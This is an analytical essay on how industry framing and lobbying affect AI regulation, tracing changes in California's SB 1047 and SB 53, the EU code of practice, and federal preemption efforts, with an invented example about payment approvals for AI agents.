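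An invented experiment on payment approvals for agents shows what this does to the numbers.

| What people read first | Support for mandatory approvals |
| --- | --- |
| No argument | 50% |
| A customer stuck with an unwanted laptop | 62% |
| Rules will let China take the lead | 40% |
| Both arguments | 52% |

Opinion among people who heard both sides differed by two points from opinion among people who heard neither. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about six points, so the true difference could easily be zero. A consultant could still truthfully report that framing moves opinion by 22 points, the gap between the second and third rows.

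In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames by varying how many arguments people heard and how strong those arguments were. They measured strength beforehand by asking other people how persuasive each argument was. A strong argument usually beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one twice, and a weak argument could push people away from the position it supported. Two strong arguments on opposite sides largely offset each other. By this account, a company gains little by repeating a weak argument, and the number of repetitions is a poor measure of its influence.

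A survey taken alone at a screen leaves out the arguments people have with each other. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of AI frames on 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, using both survey experiments and group discussions. FrameWorks does this research to find effective frames it can recommend for shifting public debate.

Officials usually hear both sides, but not always equally. The White House staff who reviewed the e-cigarette rule, for example, met industry representatives far more often than public health experts. An obscure clause in a technical guideline may attract comments from companies alone. One-sided experiments exaggerate the effect of framing on a televised debate, but they may be a fairly good model of cases where only companies comment.

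### From a click to a vote

A legislator who clicks on a story about AI has shown interest in it, but doesn't necessarily agree with it. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages on state legislators and found that narratives meant to promote early childcare policies could reduce support for them. If they had counted only clicks, they might have recommended those narratives to childcare campaigns.

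Some experiments measure positions on real bills. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how the political scientist Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators in person. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so each bill had some legislators who had been briefed on it and many who had not. Zelizer then looked at how the information changed their positions. A researcher could do the same with a bill on AI agents, describing it to some legislators as a consumer protection measure and to others as a burden on small shops. The caucus would have to agree to let half its members hear the less useful version.

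Even a changed position is several steps from a law. Leaders decide which bills get a vote, committees rewrite them, and an agency may later write the decisive wording. Most survey respondents will never take part in this process. Their opinions matter if legislators notice them and fear losing votes, which is more likely over data centres than over what a shopping agent is allowed to do.

Publicity can also make a bill harder to pass. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, summarises research by Mary Layton Atkinson and John Lovett on news coverage of Congress. Atkinson found that reporters concentrate on bills that divide the parties and write more about the conflict than the contents, and that this reduces public support for change. Lovett found that coverage draws in more rank-and-file members and makes it harder for leaders to hold an agreement together. A company that wants no rules on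 AI agents could therefore benefit from a widely covered dispute, even if most of the articles sided with its critics.

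## Tracing a frame into the text of a rule

If a frame changes officials' minds, the effect should eventually appear in the wording of a bill or rule. Analysts can look for it by comparing dated drafts with what each group had asked for.

### Comparing drafts one obligation at a time

The analyst first collects every available dated version of the text, including introduced and amended bills, proposed and final rules, leaked drafts and marked-up copies from White House review. The analyst then splits each version into obligations. An obligation is one instruction, with an actor, a verb such as "must" or "may", an action and an object. Comparing whole documents can hide individual changes, because one revision can drop one duty, tighten another and leave 50 alone.

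The analyst then records what happened to each obligation and looks for an earlier demand that matches the change. The table shows this for the invented rule on payment approvals for AI agents, with some further obligations added.

| March proposal | September rule | Change | Who had asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get approval before every payment | Get approval before payments above $500 | Substance | Trade group |
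| Report unwanted purchases within 3 days | Report them within 10 days | Substance | Trade group and consumer group |
| Publish error rates every year | No such duty | Dropped | Nobody |
| Keep payment logs for two years | Keep payment logs for two years | None | Trade group had wanted six months |
| No such duty | Tell shops that the buyer is an agent | New | Shopkeepers' association |

Only the first change points to the trade group alone. The consumer group also wanted a longer reporting deadline, and something outside the docket probably explains why the error rates disappeared. The failed demand about logs belongs in the table too, because listing only successes would exaggerate the trade group's power.

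This shows at most that the trade group's remedy reached the text. An analyst can't tell from the phrase "payments above $500" whether officials were worried about red tape for small shops or thought small purchases were easy to refund. Their reasons are more likely to be in the explanation that accompanies the text, such as the preamble of a US rule, the recitals of an EU law, or a governor's veto message. Officials write these explanations for courts and the public, so the analyst should check them against emails, meeting notes and earlier drafts.

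### What similarity scores miss

Software can compare thousands of obligations, but most similarity scores depend heavily on wording. A simple one is

similarity = 2 × words in common ÷ total words in both sentences.

Here are the scores for three revisions of the sentence "An AI agent must obtain its user's approval before every payment."

| Revision | Score | Effect on the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
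| An AI agent may obtain its user's approval before every payment. | 0.91 | Abolishes it |
| An AI agent must obtain its user's approval before every payment above $500. | 0.92 | Exempts small payments |
| No payment may proceed until the person who runs the AI agent has agreed. | 0.24 | Almost none |

The score is lowest for the least important revision. More advanced software represents each sentence as a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, but it makes similar mistakes. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used such software on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then checked 150 pairs of obligations by hand, asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. The two researchers agreed well on which changes were edits and which were substantive (a kappa of 0.82), but the software's labels matched their final labels poorly (a kappa of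 0.14). Among the obligations that had attracted the most comments, the software classified 58 as merely edited, and the human check reduced that count to 15.

The choice of method can reverse the overall finding. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* compared 954 pairs of proposed and final US rules and found that about 13,700 proposed obligations disappeared and only about 2,050 reappeared in modified form. By contrast, Fan and Yao's software classified fewer than 2% of proposed obligations as dropped.

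Leahey's program matches duties by their grammar, so it can count a rewritten duty as removed, as Leahey acknowledges. Fan and Yao's software matches more loosely, so it may pair a dropped duty with a different one on the same subject. The samples also differ. Leahey covers many agencies, and the share of duties that survived ranged from 19% at the Interior Department to 57% at the Treasury.

Similarity scores help find passages that may have changed, but a person still has to decide what each change does. Switches between a requirement and a permission are easier to search for. In Leahey's data, fewer than 1% of surviving obligations switched in this way, so an analyst could read every case in which "must" became "may".

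### Why studies of public comments disagree

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 US rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them. They found that businesses had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses' influence grew with their share of the commenters.

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules. The agency responded to the vast majority of campaigns, but there was little consistency between what the campaigns asked for and the final rules. A 2015 rule about which waters federal law protects was in line with the majority of comments, but this is weak evidence of their influence because those commenters were supporting what the agency had already proposed. The agency's head told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported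 the proposal. About 90% of the comments came from campaigns.

Alexander Love's 2026 study, which Tran and colleagues summarise, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. A company cited in a rule's preamble therefore can't assume that it changed the rule. Even when the text did change, the agency may have had its own reasons for changing it.

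Fan and Yao examined 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0% of obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. When they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference.

Commenters addressed 684 of the obligations, or 5.6%. The agency revised more than 6,000, so by this count roughly nine in ten of the revised obligations must have drawn no comment. That seems hard to reconcile with the influence Yackee and Yackee found, but the count may underrepresent the most detailed comments. More than half of all EPA comments were attachments with no text in the web form, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of only a sample of these from the rulemakings they studied. Companies often put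 their specific requests in such attachments.

The studies disagree partly because they cover different kinds of rules. The rules Yackee and Yackee studied attracted an average of about 50 comments each, while one rule in Balla and colleagues' study, on power plant emissions, attracted 363 separate campaigns. On an obscure rule, businesses may be almost the only group to supply details an agency can use. Most campaign letters only support or oppose a proposal, which gives officials little to write into the text.

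Studies also define influence differently. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. More than half of the requests to clarify wording led to a change, but requests for a different policy succeeded much less often. Counting both kinds of change therefore makes agencies look more responsive than counting only policy changes.

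Finally, comparing a proposed rule with the final one misses influence before the proposal and can't separate the effect of comments from that of lobbying during White House review. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* describes a study in which Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used plagiarism software to measure changes during that review. Rules changed more when interest groups lobbied more. The Center, which wants stronger public protections, reads the results as evidence that the review favours deregulation. But the software measured how much text changed, so someone still has to read the changes to see who benefited.

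### How often lobbyists change the frame

Studies of individual political fights can make reframing look easy. In one such fight, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop the Pentagon from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. He lacked the votes to win by arguing that the gas was dangerous, so he argued that the president had ignored the Senate's right to be consulted, and he won.

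In *Washington*, Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) retell this story but point out that such examples don't show how often reframing succeeds. They followed 98 issues in Washington, did more than 300 interviews, and returned to each issue 18 to 24 months later to see whether the arguments had changed. They concluded that full or partial reframing was "exceedingly rare". The team published its wider findings in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The 98 issues were selected at random, according to *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues), which makes them a much better guide to how often reframing succeeds than famous victories are.

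Berry and colleagues attribute the rarity of reframing to limited resources, political realities and people's existing beliefs. Opponents also respond with their own frames. President George W. Bush's White House tried to rename "private" Social Security accounts "personal" accounts after the public reacted badly to the idea of privatisation, but the new term never caught on.

Two years may be too short to see some frames change, and the people working on many of the issues probably already knew them well. Lobbyists may have more room to reframe a newer issue such as AI agents. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that a new slogan transformed a long-running debate in a few weeks.

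Votes can also change while frames stay much the same. The House of Representatives endorsed a plan for a giant particle accelerator in 1991 and voted against it a year later. According to the political scientist Bryan Jones, legislators' underlying preferences hadn't changed, but the budget deficit had become a bigger national concern, which made the cost argument more effective.

### California's two safety bills

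California's SB 1047 and SB 53 make a useful comparison. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both were aimed at the most powerful AI models, but Governor Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second a year later.

| | SB 1047 before the August 2024 amendments | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed in September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against serious harm | Take "reasonable care" to prevent it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
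| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | A board, but no new division | The emergency services office receives incident reports |
| False statements | Could be perjury, a crime | Civil penalties | Civil penalties |

The August amendments are the best-documented example of a company changing the bill's text. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the new division and to limit the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. Wiener announced changes on both points in August and said the amendments reflected many but not all of Anthropic's requests.

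Anthropic's frame also fits the amendments. The company wanted the law to hold developers responsible for disasters instead of setting detailed rules based on immature science. But the influence had limits, since OpenAI and others still opposed the amended bill and the Center for AI Safety, one of its sponsors, still supported it.

Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Taken literally, that objection supports covering smaller models too. But SB 53 also covers only models above a computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. So his stated objection doesn't explain why he signed that bill.

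The biggest difference is in what companies have to do. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In his veto message, Newsom had also warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and lighter duties fit that concern better. The innovation frame is therefore a plausible influence. But expert advice could also explain the change, because after the veto Newsom appointed experts to advise on frontier AI, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency.

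The history of outside audits in these bills could help separate the two explanations. SB 1047 would have required such audits, and the experts' report also favoured independent assessment. A July 2025 version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The experts' advice doesn't explain that change, so an analyst should look at letters and meetings from that summer to see who asked for it.

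Industry groups made similar arguments about innovation and conflicting state laws against SB 53, but it still passed. Their frames had hardly changed since 2024, while the duties had become much lighter and Anthropic, a leading developer, now endorsed the bill.

#### The words about AI acting alone

Neither bill was specifically about AI agents, but both covered harm by AI acting with little or no supervision. The wording changed twice:

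- SB 1047 as introduced in February 2024 referred to a model that "autonomously engages" in conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.
- SB 1047 as passed referred to a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- SB 53 refers to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Suppose an agent commits a huge theft while an employee occasionally checks its activity log. That might count as limited oversight under SB 1047, but a company could argue that the checks were meaningful and that SB 53's clause doesn't apply. A similarity score would barely reflect the difference between the two clauses. Neither would cover the unwanted laptop, because SB 1047 required mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

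The narrower phrase favours developers, but that doesn't show they asked for it. New York's legislature passed a bill with the phrase "no meaningful human intervention" in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so legislative staff in one state may have borrowed it from the other. To attribute the change to a company, an analyst would need a letter or email in which the company requested it before it first appeared in a draft.

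### Europe's code of practice and the delay to the AI Act

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code followed in July 2025. Companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on the drafts, and developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

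The second draft of the code included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess, but the third moved it to a list of further risks to consider. Companies had pressed for a simpler and narrower code, while civil society groups objected that the change weakened protection for fundamental rights. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also tells developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other dangers.

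The final text is a mixed result for industry, although a comparison of only the second and third drafts would show a win. The drafters may also have thought that other parts of EU law were better suited to addressing discrimination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, saying it went beyond the AI Act.

The later delay to the Act's high-risk rules is easier to trace. In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause, saying unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The next day, a European Commission spokesperson ruled out a pause or grace period. In November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for most high-risk uses.

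The Commission had publicly rejected a pause, so prior agreement with the companies is a weak explanation for the later delay. Their campaign could have changed its mind, but the technical standards companies needed for compliance were also late, and the US government was criticising European technology rules. The official reason for the delay was the missing standards, which were a real problem whether or not companies complained.

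The companies also got less than they wanted. They had asked for a pause that covered general-purpose models, but the duties for those models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's proposal would have started the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most uses. The final law made that the fixed start date. An analyst can therefore claim only that the competitiveness frame may have helped delay the high-risk rules.

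In a Leiden University master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) compared responses to the EU's 2020 consultation with the AI Act as adopted. Ideas about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the Act than broad statements about values or strategy. Lake argues that lawmaking filters out claims that officials can't turn into enforceable duties, whoever makes them.

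This is plausible, but a law will naturally resemble a letter about record-keeping more than one about Europe's place in the world, even if the second letter persuaded the officials. Lake doesn't claim to show who caused the outcome. The practical advice for tracing a frame is to search the operative text for the remedy and the recitals for the frame.

### Preemption: one frame, different results

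Preemption is a stronger test because supporters repeated nearly the same argument in several institutions. They said a patchwork of state AI laws would slow American companies and help China. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that in July 2026 AI companies and their backers were still consistently demanding a single national framework.

| Date | Who decided | Proposal | Result |
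| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | House of Representatives | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Passed as part of a budget bill |
| Late June 2025 | Senate negotiators | A five-year version with exceptions, tied to federal broadband money | Deal collapsed |
| July 1, 2025 | Full Senate | Remove the ban from the bill | Passed 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Congressional leaders | Add preemption to the annual defence bill | Left out |
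| December 11, 2025 | President Trump | Sue states over AI laws and withhold some federal money | Signed as an executive order |

Congress had still not passed a national AI law by the November 2026 midterms.

The patchwork frame was present in all of these attempts, while several other things varied, so the frame can't by itself explain why some succeeded and others failed.

One factor was how many people had to agree. The House majority passed the ban as part of a huge budget bill that its members had many other reasons to support. In the Senate, objections from a few Republicans could endanger the deal. The president could sign an order without a vote.

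The versions also differed in legal force. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing their laws. An executive order can't override a state law on its own, but it can direct officials to challenge the law in court or try to put financial pressure on the state. Counting the order as a full victory for the industry would be misleading, because the version that succeeded was also the weakest.

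States and their supporters in Congress also stood to lose power or money. Governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the five-year version, withdrew her support because the exceptions didn't protect children and artists well enough. She wanted Congress to pass federal protections before blocking state ones. Someone could hold this view and still think a patchwork of state laws is a problem, but the ban offered no national rules to replace them.

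The 99–1 vote also exaggerates how many senators rejected preemption. After the deal collapsed, even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it. The positions senators took before the collapse are a better measure of support.

The frame may still have mattered. In his order, President Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", so the administration had clearly adopted the frame. It may also have helped keep preemption on the agenda after each defeat. To test whether the frame was necessary, researchers would need a similar attempt that used a different argument, such as consumer safety, and this series has no close match.

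The opponents' frame is easier to trace into the text. The House ban had no specific exception for child safety laws. The five-year version added one after opponents argued that the ban would leave children unprotected. A draft of the executive order that leaked in November 2025 called for a federal law overriding state ones, and the signed version added that the proposed law should not override child safety protections. The administration accommodated the child safety frame while keeping its main goal, but we can't tell from these changes which opponent was responsible, because legislators, parents' groups and state officials had all made the argument.

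These exceptions would barely help the person with the unwanted laptop. A state law on payment approvals could still be preempted, because it protects adult shoppers as well as children. The outcome would depend on the federal law's exact wording. If it displaced only rules on developing AI models, a state might still be free to regulate purchases by agents.

### When there is no draft to compare

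If an agency never proposes a rule on what AI agents can buy, researchers can still look for evidence that officials considered one. US agencies publish lists of rules they plan to write, so an entry that disappears after meetings with industry is worth investigating. Internal emails may contain an early outline, and former staff may remember why the agency stopped working on the rule.

A petition can also create a record, because anyone may ask a federal agency to make a rule, and an agency that refuses normally has to explain why. In an EPA example from the *DOCKET* benchmark, petitioners wanted the agency to change which companies had to meet its renewable fuel requirements. The agency refused, partly because the petitioners hadn't shown that the change would make the programme more effective. It also said that one group they wanted to cover didn't fit well with its legal authority over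 refineries, importers and blenders.

These reasons call for different checks. Suppose a consumer group petitions an agency to require approval before AI agents make payments. If the agency replies that there is too little evidence of unwanted purchases, the analyst can check complaint records and ask whether companies withheld data. If the agency says it has no authority, the analyst should read the statute and see how the agency has interpreted it in other cases. An industry argument is a more plausible explanation if the agency had claimed the authority before and changed its view after companies objected.

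The agency's rules for other products can serve as a comparison. If it requires approval for similar payments by banking apps but not by AI agents, it has chosen to treat agents differently, and its reasons may show whether it accepted the industry's frame. If it has gone years without regulating similar payments, its inaction on agents may just be its usual practice.
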